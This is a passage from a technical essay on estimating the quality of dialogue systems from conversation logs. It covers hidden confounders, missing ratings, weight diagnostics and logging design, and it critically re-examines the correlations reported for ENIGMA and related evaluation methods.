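The question has no effect on ratings, so every policy has a value of 0.60. But most logged sessions with a question involve simple requests. Sessions with a question have an average rating of 0.78, compared with 0.42 for sessions without one.

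A model fitted to the transcripts correctly estimates that the agent asks in 50% of sessions. For a target policy that asks in 80%, the weights are 1.6 for sessions with the question and 0.4 for sessions without it, and the estimate is $0.8 \times 0.78 + 0.2 \times 0.42 \approx 0.71$. The stationary ratio compares the same frequencies, so it gives the same weights and the same error. A value function predicts 0.78 and 0.42, so it also gives 0.71. More data would not change these figures. Even if the question lowered every rating by 0.1, all three methods would still give higher estimates to policies that ask it more often.

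The propensities that the agent actually used, 0.8 and 0.2, would remove the bias. They give weights of 1 for simple requests. For complicated ones, they give 4 with a question and 0.25 without, and the estimate is

$$0.4 \times 1 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 1 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 4 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.60.$$

Fitted propensities can work better than the true ones when the log contains everything the agent reacted to, but the true ones are far better when the log omits something the agent saw, such as the customer's account screen. A machine that randomizes its replies can record the probability of each reply without storing that screen, but a human agent can't.

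*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains why hidden variables are a problem for stationary-ratio correction in general. The ratio that would correct the log depends on the hidden variable, but an analyst can estimate only the behavior policy averaged over that variable, which is not enough to determine the target policy's value.

In *Off-policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Latent Confounders*, Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2020) recover such ratios by treating the recorded states and actions as indirect evidence of the hidden variable. Conversations may contain such evidence, for instance when an agent writes "I can see that your payment failed". However, the method requires a model of how the hidden variable relates to the logged data, and the analyst has to justify that model without observing the variable.

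### When users choose which system answers

In a log that pools several systems, hidden causes can also affect which system handles the session. The earlier formula for pooled propensities assumed that this depended only on the opening message. But *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of a reader who likes concise prose, chooses a model known for it and then rates its summaries more favorably than other readers might.

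Jin and Syrgkanis combine the log with a small experiment that assigns models to users at random and a simulator that reruns any model on stored prompts. The simulator produces the model's outputs, not the user's reactions. Let $r^*(x,m)$ be the average rating in the experiment for output $m$ to prompt $x$. The value of model $a$ on that prompt is then

$$q(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim p_{\mathrm{sim}}(\cdot \mid x,a)}\,[\,r^*(x,m)\,].$$

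The argument has four steps:

1. Chance assigns the models in the experiment, so users with a hidden taste for concise prose are no more likely than others to get the concise model.
2. A model sees the prompt but not the user's taste. Given the prompt, the output is therefore also unrelated to that taste, and $r^*(x,m)$ averages over everyone who might send the prompt.
3. Users rate a given text the same way whoever chose the model, so $r^*$ also applies outside the experiment.
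4. Rerunning the model shows how often it produces each output, and averaging $r^*$ over these outputs gives its value.

The log does not appear in the formula. It can reduce sampling error, but only the experiment and the simulator determine the answer. The experiment must still cover the kinds of output that the model produces, and its prompts must be representative if the goal is an average over all prompts.

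A small randomized experiment can give a more accurate estimate than a large confounded log. In the account-screen example, if a coin flip decided whether to ask the clarifying question in each of 200 sessions, the estimate for the target policy would have a standard error of about 0.025. The estimate from the log has a bias of 0.11, which more sessions would not reduce.

Jin and Syrgkanis tested six ways of combining the data, using summaries of 48 news articles by 20 systems. An LLM judged the summaries, and each of four invented user types gave different weights to qualities such as accuracy and conciseness. The researchers created both the log and the experiment by resampling these summaries. The table gives the root mean squared error in the systems' average scores for four approaches, with 20,000 logged ratings and different numbers of randomized ones.

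| Use of the data | 100 randomized | 200 randomized | 800 randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Log, corrected with the experiment | 0.046 | 0.041 | 0.031 |
| Experiment only | 0.109 | 0.081 | 0.060 |
| Experiment, with text features learned from the log | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

The confounded log gave better results than 800 randomized ratings alone, so its bias was smaller than the error from fitting a model of free text to so few ratings. The best method used the log to learn which features of a summary to consider, then used only the experiment to learn how those features affect ratings.

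However, that method was the worst of the six at choosing the best system for each article. On a second benchmark, which scored software fixes, it was among the best when the score mostly reflected the size and focus of the change, but fell behind when fixing the bug counted for more. A developer would need to know in advance which features matter to users.

Jin and Syrgkanis also say that their argument doesn't cover multi-turn conversations. After the first reply, the user's next message may reflect the hidden taste, and the model responds to that message, so the second step of their argument fails. Randomly assigning whole sessions to systems still compares those systems fairly, and the sessions can serve as an unconfounded log for importance weighting. But rerunning a new system on stored prompts can't produce its later turns without a simulated user.

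### Sessions without a rating

Many users leave without rating the conversation. The usual correction models the probability $\hat p(\tau)$ that a session gets a rating, given its transcript, and divides by it:

$$\hat V = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{m_i}{\hat p(\tau_i)}\,w(\tau_i)\,R_i,$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if session $i$ has a rating and 0 otherwise. A rated session with a probability of 0.25 therefore stands in for four sessions, three of which probably went unrated. Ozolcer and Bae used a correction of this kind for the fifth of turns that their users left unrated.

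The correction works if the transcript accounts for who gives a rating. For example, dissatisfied customers may rate less often but usually complain in their last message. The model can then assign sessions with complaints a lower probability of being rated, which gives more weight to the few that are. But if customers who hang up never see the survey, their probability of giving a rating is zero, and no weighting of the rated sessions can represent them.

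The correction also fails when the decision to rate depends on satisfaction in ways the transcript doesn't show. Suppose a system satisfies 60% of customers, who would rate it 1, while the rest would rate it 0. If 80% of satisfied customers and 20% of dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the average rating is $0.48/0.56 \approx 0.86$. If the transcripts look alike, the model gives every session the same 0.56 probability of being rated, so dividing by it leaves the average at 0.86. A second system might satisfy only 50% of customers and annoy the others so much that only 5% of them leave a rating. If 80% of its satisfied customers still leave one, its average would be 0.94, and it would look better than the first.

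Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* that standard value estimates remain unbiased when recorded information explains which outcomes are missing, but can be biased when whether an outcome is missing depends on the outcome itself. Nobody can tell which case applies from the recorded data alone. In their example, people rate only films they enjoy, so comedy and horror both get five stars. They also warn against giving missing outcomes an arbitrary penalty, because its size can determine the result. Without any assumption about the missing ratings, the first system's value could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.92.

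Further data can narrow this range. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, recover missing rewards by using later states as "shadow variables", which are related to the missing outcome but do not otherwise affect whether it is missing. Nothing follows a final rating in the transcript, but a help line could check whether the customer called again about the same problem. This would work only if calling again had no link to leaving a rating except through satisfaction, which is doubtful for customers who simply like to respond. The help line could also send reminders to randomly chosen customers, since a reminder changes who responds but probably not how satisfied they were with the conversation.

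### What the usual checks can detect

The following table applies common checks to the earlier examples, with 2,400 sessions in each log and correct propensities given the transcript.

| Check | Sellers never make the mistake | Sellers make it once in 1,000 sessions | Hidden account screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the self-normalized estimate | 0.24 too high | About 0.11 either way, by chance | 0.11 too high |
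| Average weight | 0.7 | About 1 | About 1 |
| Effective sample size | 2,400 | About 27 | About 1,765 |
| Share of weights above 50 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Calibration error of the propensities | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Target's bookings without a similar one in the log | 30% | 0% | 0% |

Effective sample size falls when the weights are uneven. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) studies policies that generate many answers and return the one with the highest score. On a set of 3,973 math problems, choosing among 256 answers cut the effective sample size to about 25. With 512 answers it was about 10, and only one problem in 200 had a weight above zero. But when a mistake is missing from the log, all the weights are equal, so the effective sample size equals the actual sample size and does not reveal the gap.

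The effective sample size can also be high because the analyst has smoothed the weights. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, compared five language-model policies on 4,961 prompts, using GPT-5's scores in place of human ratings. Smoothing raised the effective sample size from less than 1% of the log to more than 80%, but the weighted estimates ranked only 47% of policy pairs correctly, about what guessing would achieve.

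They attribute this to poor coverage, which they measure by the probability the target policy assigns to the logged replies. They set a threshold that 90% of the target policy's own replies meet, but only 19% to 49% of logged replies met it. They recommend at least 70% before relying on a log. In their formula for the smallest possible standard error, though, coverage this low increases the error by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.1. They report factors of 24 to 61. If those figures describe the whole formula, most of the increase must come from uneven weights within the covered region. Smoothing hides that unevenness by replacing the correct weights with different ones.

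The share of clipped weights can be just as misleading. In the middle column, clipping at 50 affects only 0.1% of sessions, but the wrong bookings in those sessions should carry 30% of the total weight. Clipping raises the self-normalized estimate from 0.66 to about 0.85. It would be more useful to report the share of total weight that clipping removes, which is 25% here.

A calibration check can detect a poor model of the behavior policy or of who leaves a rating, but it can't detect a hidden cause. In the account-screen example, a prediction of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated despite the hidden cause. The check is also a weak test for rare replies. Predicting 0.01 for a reply with a true probability of 0.001 adds only 0.009 to the calibration error but makes the reply's weight ten times too small.

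An analyst who has the old system can run a more direct test by evaluating a copy of it against its own log, where all the weights should be 1. Landesberg and Narayan tried this and got an effective sample size of only 26% of the log, so the reply probabilities they computed were unreliable.

Comparing embeddings can reveal kinds of reply that are missing from the log, and it requires neither ratings nor propensities. But it can miss a reply that means the opposite of a logged one. It also covers only the target's replies to logged histories, so it can't show how conversations would have continued after the target's own mistakes. Landesberg and Narayan also compare the distributions of an automatic judge's scores, which is a weaker test because very different replies can get the same score.

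None of these checks detects the hidden account screen. A small sample of sessions in which people talk to the target system and rate it could reveal the screen, provided that nearly all of them leave a rating. Landesberg and Narayan audit automatic judges in a similar way. They collect some trusted scores for each new policy and test whether the judge's average error is zero. The test flagged a deliberately unhelpful policy for which the judge's scores were off by 0.31 on average.

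### What to record from now on

Operators can avoid some of these problems in future logs by randomizing replies and recording the probabilities. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out which probabilities to use for single recommendations that a user either accepts or rejects. If $\mu(a,x)$ is the chance that the user accepts recommendation $a$ in context $x$, the best logging policy for ordinary importance sampling is

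$$\beta^*(a\mid x) \propto \pi(a\mid x)\sqrt{\mu(a,x)}.$$

If the original clarifying-question ratings of 0.9 and 0.4 are treated as chances of satisfying the user, the logging policy should ask in 86% of sessions to give the most precise estimate for a target policy that asks in 80%. Asking in 50% would require about 3.8 times as many sessions for the same precision, and running the target policy itself would require 11% more.

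The formula favors well-rated replies because sessions with a rating of zero add nothing to the sum in ordinary importance sampling. These sessions do affect a self-normalized estimate. The corresponding calculation replaces $\mu$ with the average squared distance between the rating and the target's value, which makes the best share of questions 67%. An operator who wants to learn about a system's failures should therefore be careful with the original formula.

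When the operator knows neither the future target policy nor the ratings, choosing uniformly among all actions minimizes the worst-case error, but it can require far more data. In a simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, 1,000 observations from a policy that chose among the ten most promising recommendations were as informative as 100,000 from a uniform policy. The target policy also chose among ten top recommendations, which favored the narrower log. That log would lack coverage for a target policy that chose other recommendations.

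Choosing uniformly at random makes no sense for free text, but a dialogue system could draft several acceptable replies and choose among them with recorded probabilities, much as NJFun did with its prompts. Douglas and colleagues do not consider conversations. In a conversation, randomizing at only a few important turns would keep the weights moderate.

Jin and Syrgkanis point out that operators can also store the prompts, retrieved documents and tool results that a system used, to run other models on the same inputs later. For conversations, it would help to record the system's version, how the user was assigned to it and whether the service asked for a rating. A help line can't record propensities for its human agents, but it can assign customers to them at random and save what was on the agents' screens.

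## How the estimates have compared with human ratings

Few researchers have checked estimates from conversation logs against the scores that systems got when people talked to them. The most extensive check is in the 2021 paper on ENIGMA, the method that fits stationary ratios to conversations. It covers flight-booking agents and casual chatbots, all weak by 2026 standards.

For each system, these studies compare an estimated average with the average from conversations with people, and report the correlation between the two across systems. Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs of averages lie to a straight line. Spearman correlation uses only their rank order. Both equal 1 for perfect agreement and are about 0 when the averages are unrelated.

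### Flight-booking agents

Jiang and colleagues trained their 24 automated sellers on different amounts of data, from 5,000 conversations to the full corpus. The 20 participants held 100 sessions with each seller, and ENIGMA evaluated each seller using only the sessions with the other 23.

If ENIGMA returned the log's mean score regardless of the seller's replies, the correlation under this design would be −1, because leaving out a good seller's sessions lowers the mean of the rest. The design therefore rules out this explanation for a high correlation.

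The comparison method was self-play, in which each seller talked to a simulated customer. The table shows Pearson correlations for three scores and the average Spearman correlation.

| Sellers | Method | Flight score | Status score | Overall score | Average Pearson | Average Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 | ENIGMA | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All 24 | Self-play | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
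| Better sellers only | ENIGMA | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Better sellers only | Self-play | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

The paper reports an average Spearman correlation of 0.87 for ENIGMA among the better sellers, but the three correlations being averaged give 0.89. Two standard language measures, BLEU and perplexity, had average correlations close to zero. BLEU counts words shared with a reference reply, and perplexity measures how well a model predicts human text.

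With 24 sellers, the 95% interval for the average Pearson correlation is about 0.91 to 0.98 for ENIGMA and 0.46 to 0.87 for self-play. Both intervals are calculated as if the sellers were independent, although they were all versions of one model.

The better sellers are those with a flight score above 0.5, a status score above 0.7 and an overall score above 0.65. Correlations usually fall when the systems are more alike, even if the estimates are as accurate as before. A threefold drop in the variance of the true scores would explain ENIGMA's fall in correlation from 0.96 to 0.89. Self-play's fall from 0.73 to 0.37 would require a drop of more than sevenfold, but the sellers are the same for both methods, so self-play probably does estimate good sellers less accurately. Both methods could easily identify the very bad sellers.

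These scores measure whether the seller completed the task, not what the customer thought of the conversation. A seller that books the right flight can get full marks even if its questions irritated the customer. According to the main text, each participant gives a score from 0 to 1, but in the appendix, software reports the scores at the end of the conversation.

The participants were also unlike ordinary customers, as all were doctoral students in mathematics, statistics, computer science and operations research. The software offered them prepared messages, such as one giving the origin and destination, though they could also write their own. They were instructed to use a similar tone with every seller. These conditions make the customer's side of the dialogue more uniform and probably easier to learn from a log.

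The sellers' replies were also uniform. Jiang and colleagues considered removing sessions in which a logged seller had said nearly the same things as the target. They report that this would delete most of the cancellation requests, which all the sellers handled in much the same way, and leave ENIGMA unable to make a reasonable estimate. The correlation of 0.96 therefore depends on the log containing many conversations almost identical to those the target would have had.

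### Casual chatbots

The second test used conversations from *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019), which studied how repetition, questions and unusual words affect people's opinions of a chatbot. Crowdworkers chatted with a bot for six turns, with each side playing an assigned character. They then answered eight questions, including how much they enjoyed the conversation, how well the bot listened and whether it seemed human. For a ninth question, they picked the bot's character from two descriptions.

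These scores are real opinions, unlike the flight-booking scores, but a higher score isn't always better. The best score for asking questions is 3 out of 4, because 4 means the bot asked too many. Jiang and colleagues also report a tenth score, called "reward", without defining it.

Jiang and colleagues count 29 agents, while See and colleagues list 28 configurations of their chatbot and a set of conversations between people. Most of the configurations use the same model, or a fine-tuned version of it, with different settings. Four, for example, differ only in how heavily they penalize word pairs that the bot has already used.

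Jiang and colleagues also give the log's size as 3,316 sessions where they describe the dataset, but as 2,616 where they compare their data with other studies. The smaller number can't be the whole dataset, because more than 100 crowdworkers rated each of the 28 configurations, which makes at least 2,800 sessions. It is probably the number left after some filtering, but they don't explain the difference of 700 sessions.

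As before, ENIGMA evaluated each chatbot from sessions with the others. For self-play, each chatbot talked to a copy of itself, and a model trained on the rated sessions scored the conversations. The table shows averages over the ten scores. Its last column uses the Spearman correlation to estimate the share of chatbot pairs that a method would order correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. This estimate assumes normally distributed averages.

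| Method | Average Pearson | Lowest Pearson | Average Spearman | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENIGMA, all sessions | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 87% |
| ENIGMA, half the sessions | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 79% |
| ENIGMA, a tenth of the sessions | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 68% |
| ENIGMA, near-copies removed | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 68% |
| Self-play, all sessions | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 65% |
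| Self-play, near-copies removed | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.14 | 55% |
| BERTScore | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 68% |
| Eight text features combined | 0.54 | −0.03 | 0.47 | 66% |

BERTScore compares the meaning of a chatbot's reply with that of a human reply to the same message. The eight features include repetition and the share of replies that contain a question mark.

The gap between Pearson and Spearman correlations comes partly from a few chatbots with very low ratings. In See and colleagues' results, 20 of the 28 configurations had average enjoyment scores between 2.78 and 3.07 on the four-point scale, and the other eight scored from 2.10 to 2.56. A method can get a high Pearson correlation by giving those eight low estimates, even if it orders the other 20 almost at random.

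The share of word pairs that a chatbot repeats from its earlier messages has a Pearson correlation of 0.94 with the human score for avoiding repetition, but a Spearman correlation of only 0.26. (Both figures omit the sign, since more repetition lowers the score.) Two configurations with no control on repetition repeated 36% and 47% of their word pairs and had by far the worst scores. Among the other configurations, the share of repeated pairs is a poor guide to which chatbots people found less repetitive.

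### Correlations higher than a perfect estimate should reach

The human averages contain sampling error too. Enjoyment ratings of a single configuration have a standard deviation of about 0.95, so an average over 100 sessions has a standard error of about 0.1. The averages of the 28 configurations have a standard deviation of only 0.26. Estimates that exactly matched every chatbot's true enjoyment score would therefore be expected to have a correlation of about 0.93 with the measured averages.

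ENIGMA's correlation for enjoyment was 0.97. For interestingness it was 0.95, where the same calculation gives an expected limit of about 0.90, and for recognizing the character it was 0.94, where the expected limit is about 0.87. Each result is near the top of the range that chance variation would produce for a perfect estimator, even though ENIGMA should have some error of its own.

Chance may be the explanation, since the scores come from the same sessions and are not independent. Alternatively, the true averages may have influenced the choice of settings or when training stopped. Jiang and colleagues list their settings but don't explain how they chose most of them. An analyst evaluating a new system has no true average to consult and should probably expect a correlation below 0.97.

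### With a tenth of the log

In its main text, the ENIGMA paper presents the result for a tenth of the log as evidence that the method needs little data, because ENIGMA still outperforms self-play and the text features. In the appendix, the paper states that ENIGMA "becomes very inaccurate" with so few sessions.

The statements in the main text and the appendix are compatible because they use different standards. The main text compares the estimates' correlations to those of weak alternatives, while the appendix considers how far the estimates are from the true averages. The appendix is more useful to a developer who needs to predict a rating.

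Even for ranking, ENIGMA's average Spearman correlation is 0.52 when it uses a tenth of the sessions, slightly below BERTScore's 0.53. The main text leaves out this result. BERTScore needs human replies for comparison, but no ratings.

ENIGMA's estimates can also be compared with direct evaluation. Based on the spread of See and colleagues' ratings, about 15 rated conversations with each chatbot should give a correlation of 0.66 with the full enjoyment averages. ENIGMA's correlation for enjoyment was also 0.66 when it used a tenth of the log, or roughly nine sessions per chatbot, with none from the chatbot being evaluated. This saves a team that already has such a log about 15 conversations for each new system, but collecting the log for this purpose would make little sense.

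### Without near-copies of the target

In the hardest test, Jiang and colleagues removed every session in which the target's reply to each logged history had an edit distance of at most 15 from the logged reply. ENIGMA's average Pearson correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.65.

The remaining correlation had to come from the encoder's ability to treat different replies as alike, because the exact weights were all zero. The chatbots from See and colleagues choose replies by greedy search or beam search, which makes them deterministic, so a session gets zero weight if it contains a reply that the target would not have given. Every session that remained after the removal contains at least one such reply.

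The chatbots' settings alone give a correlation almost as high as 0.65. An analyst can predict each configuration's enjoyment score from the scores at neighboring settings of the same control, for example by averaging the scores for weak and strong penalties to predict the score for a medium one. With See and colleagues' published averages, this gives a correlation of about 0.6 without using the replies. ENIGMA's correlation for enjoyment, with near-copies excluded, was 0.68, about what 16 direct conversations per chatbot would give.

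In this test, ENIGMA had a higher correlation than self-play trained on the full log for five of the ten scores, by either Pearson or Spearman. Jiang and colleagues write that ENIGMA still wins for almost all the scores, but their own detailed figures don't support this. Self-play was better on both measures for avoiding repetition, asking questions, listening and seeming human. ENIGMA had the higher average correlation mainly because self-play did very badly on interestingness, recognizing the character and the undefined reward score. When both methods used the reduced log, ENIGMA was better on all ten scores.

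An old log would probably contain few near-copies of a new system built on a different language model. The 0.65 result is more relevant to such a system, but it may still be optimistic because the remaining sessions came from versions of the same chatbot.

### Scoring replies from an unseen system

Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier study for the same point, *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017), in which Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues trained a model called ADEM to predict how appropriate people would find a single reply to a Twitter conversation. They collected 4,104 rated replies, written by people or produced by three automated systems. ADEM takes the conversation, the reply and a human reference reply as input. It doesn't weight a log or estimate a policy's value.

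Lowe and colleagues trained ADEM with one source of replies removed from the training data at a time, then averaged the correlations over the resulting models. The average was 0.37 on the whole test set, which contains all four sources, and 0.13 on replies from the removed source alone. Jiang and colleagues describe these figures, not quite accurately, as results with and without the target system in the data.

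The two figures differ in the test replies as well as in whether ADEM's training data included the source. Replies from one source probably vary less in quality than replies from all four, which would lower the correlation even for a source included in training. A cleaner test would train ADEM with and without one source and compare the two models on that source's replies. The published results don't include this test, although a correlation of only 0.03 for one of the automated systems suggests that systems left out of training can be a serious problem. The correlation of 0.27 that Jiang and colleagues attribute to the length of the dialogue is also for the length of the reply.

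ADEM's results also show how much averaging can raise a correlation. When trained on all four sources, ADEM had a Pearson correlation of 0.44 with the ratings of individual replies. After Lowe and colleagues averaged the scores for each source, the correlation was 0.95. Averaging removes much of the noise in individual ratings, and the averages for four sources can correlate strongly even if the model is often wrong about individual replies. ENIGMA's correlations are also between averages, so they don't show whether its weights identify good conversations.

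### A log of human agents

ENIGMA's tests used logs from dialogue systems. *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* instead trained its value functions, or critics, on MultiWOZ, a corpus of conversations between humans, which more closely resembles logs from a help line with human agents. A system's estimate is the average success that its critic predicts at the start of the 1,000 test dialogues.

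The researchers then had paid crowdworkers hold 400 dialogues with each of four systems. The workers reported whether they had achieved their goal and rated the system from 1 to 5. Each system also held 1,000 dialogues with a simulated user.

| System | Critic's estimate | Success with simulated user | Success with people | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuGPT | 52.45% | 83.3% | 90.75% | 4.34 |
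| LAVA+PLAS | 51.76% | 45.3% | 63.00% | 3.34 |
| LAVA | 48.95% | 40.0% | 63.25% | 3.44 |
| HDSA | 49.00% | 25.9% | 55.25% | 3.09 |

The critic's estimates correlate at 0.76 with success and 0.71 with the ratings. The paper's table labels these figures Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, but they match the Pearson correlations of the published averages. With only four systems, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.76 runs from about −0.75 to 0.99, so the study provides little evidence of whether the critic is accurate.

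The table also shows that a correlation can be misleading about how well the critic predicts ratings. People succeeded with AuGPT 36 percentage points more often than with HDSA, but the critic's estimates differ by less than 4 points. The researchers consider the critic's narrow confidence intervals, at most 0.09 points either way, an advantage. These intervals can't account for errors in the critic itself, since its estimate for AuGPT is 38 points too low. Discounting of later rewards may explain part of this gap, but a developer who read the estimate of 52% as the expected success rate would reject a system that succeeds 90% of the time.

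The critic's estimates may also be too high for systems trained to raise them. LAVA+PLAS is a version of LAVA that the researchers trained further to raise a critic's estimate. The evaluation critics' estimates were almost 3 points higher for LAVA+PLAS than for LAVA, which is most of the range between the four systems, but people rated the two about equally good.

The simulated user did much better in this study, where its success rates had a correlation of 0.99 with those of people. Self-play's poor results in the ENIGMA paper therefore don't show that simulation fails in general. The simulated flight customer was a neural network trained on conversations, while this simulated user followed handwritten rules and templates designed for the MultiWOZ tasks. A new task would need new rules. This simulated user also underestimated success by 7 to 29 points, most for the worst system, so it too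 was better at ranking systems than at predicting their success rates.

### Ranking systems and predicting their ratings

A correlation is enough for a team choosing among 20 versions of a chatbot, which needs only the right order, but a team deciding whether to replace its human agents needs to know the new system's rating on the same scale as theirs.

For example, suppose an estimator always returns 0.3 plus half the true value. A system with a true value of 0.9 gets an estimate of 0.75, and one with a true value of 0.2 gets 0.40. Both correlations are exactly 1, but a team that launches only systems with estimates of at least 0.8 will reject the system whose true value is 0.9.

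Some evidence suggests that ENIGMA's estimates are on the right scale. Jiang and colleagues plot the estimates during training for four sellers and four chatbots, ranging from best to worst, and in both groups the estimates settle close to the human averages. They don't report an average error across all systems, which would be more useful than another correlation.

ENIGMA was less accurate for chatbots whose true average rating was unusually high or low. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because few logged conversations had such extreme ratings. The errors grew when they removed near-copies. The estimate is therefore least reliable for a system that is better than all the old ones, which is what developers usually hope to build. The flight-booking agents showed no clear pattern of this kind, perhaps because good and bad sellers used much the same language and differed mainly in their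 booking decisions.

### Fitted propensities and DICE on the same ratings

None of these studies compares fitted propensities with a DICE method on the same human ratings. Jiang and colleagues call propensity weighting impractical for dialogue, but they didn't run it. Their results show that ENIGMA did better than self-play and several language metrics, but not whether it does better than an estimated behavior policy.

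Later work doesn't close this gap. Xiang and colleagues checked importance weights from a classifier against human preferences, but only for single replies and without a DICE method. Ozolcer and Bae used fitted propensities with a real health coach but had no human ratings of the alternative policies to compare with their estimates.

The data for a direct comparison are public. ParlAI's *Controllable Dialogue* page has the logs and ratings from the chatbot study's human evaluations, and See and colleagues also released their trained models. A researcher could leave out one chatbot at a time, fit a behavior policy to the other chatbots' pooled sessions, and compare the weighted averages with ENIGMA's estimates. This would be a hard test for propensities because the chatbots' replies are deterministic. Adding a third method that predicts ratings directly with ENIGMA's encoder would show whether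 ENIGMA's accuracy comes from the ratios or from the encoder.
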